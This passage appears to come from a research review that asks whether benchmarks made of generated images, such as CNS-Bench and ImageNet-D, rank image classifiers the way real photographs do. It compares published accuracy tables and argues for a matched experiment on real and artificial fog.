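Another explanation is that generated objects are easier to recognise, and accuracy before any weather is added supports this. The classifier scores about 95% on generated images without weather, while the ResNet-50 that Zhao and colleagues trained scores 85.2% on ordinary photographs of the same ten categories. Comparing the two networks seems fair because they do about equally well on the weather photographs (68.4% and 69.2%). At scale 1.5, accuracy is about 27 points higher on the generated images than on the weather photographs. About 10 of those points are there before the weather changes, so hidden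 nuisances in the weather photographs can't account for them.

Zhang and colleagues similarly found that CLIP did much better on their unfiltered generated images than on ImageNet or ObjectNet photographs. Barbu and colleagues also remark that simulated data is much easier for modern systems than real data.

The other 17 points could come from hidden nuisances, generated weather that is too mild, or both. Annotators could check this by marking the object's size, pose and visibility in each of the 500 photographs. If accuracy on the clear, unobstructed ones were nearly as high as on the generated images, Dünkel and colleagues would be largely right. For now, a CNS-Bench score should not be read as the accuracy to expect in real snow.

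### Whether the same models do best

A test can be too easy and still rank models correctly. We can check this for ImageNet-D using the scores Zhang and colleagues published, because they cover the same 113 categories for both ImageNet-D and ObjectNet. The table omits the vision-language models, which had only two answers to choose from.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-D (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
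| *Trained on ImageNet* | | | |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1 | 12.0 | 34.8 |
| WideResNet-101 | 69.2 | 11.0 | 34.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7 | 9.3 | 32.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 12.6 | 32.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 67.0 | 11.9 | 31.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 65.0 | 8.1 | 27.6 |
| VGG19 | 62.8 | 10.3 | 27.2 |
| *CLIP* | | | |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 21.9 | 54.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 64.1 | 21.6 | 43.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.5 | 22.0 | 42.9 |

Ordinary accuracy ranks the seven models trained on ImageNet in the same order as ObjectNet does, while ImageNet-D's rank correlation with ObjectNet is only 0.43. A developer choosing among these seven for ObjectNet's photographs would have done better to ignore ImageNet-D. The models' ImageNet-D scores are low and close together, partly because of how its makers selected the images.

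When the three CLIP models are included, ImageNet-D's correlation with ObjectNet rises to 0.77, and ordinary accuracy's correlation with ObjectNet falls to 0.19. CLIP ViT-B/16 scores slightly lower than the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but 20 points higher on ObjectNet. It is also well ahead on ImageNet-D. This is good evidence that results on generated images can reveal something about performance on photographs that ordinary accuracy doesn't. But CLIP's lead may have little to do with ImageNet-D's particular backgrounds and materials, since CLIP learned from a much wider range of images and could have an advantage on any test that looks unlike ImageNet.

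In a smaller comparison, ImageNet-C predicted results on photographs better than ImageNet-D did. Zhao and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, with style transfer (SIN) and with AugMix. On photographs with unusual weather, backgrounds and textures, AugMix did best and ordinary training worst. The order is the same on ImageNet-C, but ordinary training does best on ImageNet-D. Three versions of one network are weak evidence, however, and their order on OOD-CV's ordinary photographs was also the same as on the unusual ones.

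Recent studies outside image classification have mixed results. Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, compared real and generated drone images in two cases, with four models in each:

- **Road debris.** An image generator added debris to frames from real drone videos. All four models scored lower on the 200 generated images than on 76 real ones, but their order was the same. The best model stayed the best when the researchers repeatedly resampled the images.
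- **Traffic.** All four detectors scored higher on the generated images, but a different one came first, and three of the six pairs of detectors changed places. That is as much disagreement as one would expect from two unrelated rankings. The researchers did not resample the images in this case, so some of the reversals may be noise.

The two cases differ in task, models and generator, so comparing them can't explain why one test worked and the other did not. Zhi and colleagues also found too few small objects in the wider collection that supplied the generated traffic images. This could explain why a detector that is good at small objects would lose its lead, though they do not claim that it caused the reversals.

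*SYNCR* (2026) compares more models, testing 17 on questions about several artificial videos at once. Their ranking correlates at 0.86 and 0.92 with their rankings on two tasks that use real footage, and the correlations are still 0.78 and 0.87 after correcting for model size. The paper points out that general skill at understanding video could produce this agreement. The main doubt about the ACDC result is also that general skill could explain it.

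### Gains from training on synthetic images

Supporters of generated benchmarks also cite a training result. The ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained on generated images reached 26.12% accuracy on ObjectNet, compared with 24.78% after training on extra ImageNet photographs. The 113 shared categories contain about 18,000 test photographs, so the 1.34-point difference is probably too large to come from the choice of photographs. However, repeated training runs might vary by a point or more.

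Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of CNS-Bench images and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects, rose from 27.34% to 37.57%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 80.15% to 78.11%. The gain on ImageNet-R is large, but eight of CNS-Bench's 14 changes are styles modelled on ImageNet-R, so the network had trained on similar images. Many ImageNet-R images are drawings or paintings, so the result doesn't show how the network would handle snow or fog in photographs.

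These gains show that generated images contain useful information, but as Zhi and colleagues put it, "Useful training data are not necessarily valid test data." Training can benefit from almost any added variety. On OOD-CV, AugMix, which trains on distorted and blended copies of photographs, raised ResNet-50's accuracy in real bad weather from 69.2% to 75.2%. Adversarial training, which alters images in ways people usually can't see, raised it to 72.6%. Yet nobody would use either kind of picture to measure how well a classifier copes with snow.

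The ResNet-18 network was trained on the easy generated images that ImageNet-D leaves out, so its gain on ObjectNet is weak evidence about the images in the benchmark. Its accuracy also rose about four times as much on ImageNet-D as on ObjectNet, so most of the improvement on the generated test did not carry over to photographs.

### The missing experiment

No study yet appears to rank many classifiers on both generated weather and photographs of real weather. Existing collections of bad-weather photographs are often too small for such a comparison. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, for instance, has 101 images. If a classifier is right on 80% of 101 photographs, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between good models.

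Fog would be a good nuisance to start with, because filters, depth-based corruptions and generators can all produce it. Researchers would photograph the same objects from a tripod in clear air and in fog, then compare the real fog with artificial versions.

| Version | How to make it |
|---|---|
| Real fog | Photograph the scene again in fog |
| Pixel corruption | Apply the ImageNet-C fog filter to the clear photograph |
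| Depth-based corruption | Apply the fog formula to the clear photograph, once with measured distances and once with estimated ones |
| Edited image | Have a generative model add fog to the clear photograph |
| Generated image | Prompt for the same category, with and without fog |

*WeatherBench* (2025) shows that matched photographs are practical. The team used machines to produce haze, rain and snow in outdoor scenes, photographed each scene from a tripod, and photographed it again after it had cleared. They worked under overcast skies to keep the light steady. They built the collection for programs that remove weather from images, so a new collection would need labelled objects from many categories. It should also include natural fog, because haze machines can't cover an area as large as a valley.

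The artificial fog needs to be as strong as the real fog, and severity numbers can't ensure this. Becker and colleagues point out that severity in filter benchmarks is a program setting applied equally to every image, while physical simulations define it by distance, density or visibility. Researchers could instead measure how much contrast the object loses in the real photograph and match that loss in each altered copy. For images made from scratch, they can match only the average loss.

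About 670 objects would be enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models that disagree on 15% of the photographs. The test should include at least 50 models with similar ordinary accuracy, trained in different ways, and compare their accuracy, their ranking and their mistakes on individual scenes. Images made from scratch have no matching scene, so they can be used to compare only accuracy and ranking.

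Tests of whether artificial fog predicts how models perform in real fog should include an unrelated distortion as a control. In crowd counting, Hasan and Peng found that models rank almost identically under lens flare and depth-based haze, with a correlation of 0.944. If lens flare predicted the ranking in real fog as accurately as artificial fog did, the artificial fog would be measuring general robustness, and its realism would not help in choosing a model. Artificial fog could still be useful if it predicted how much accuracy each model loses in real fog, or which objects the model misses.
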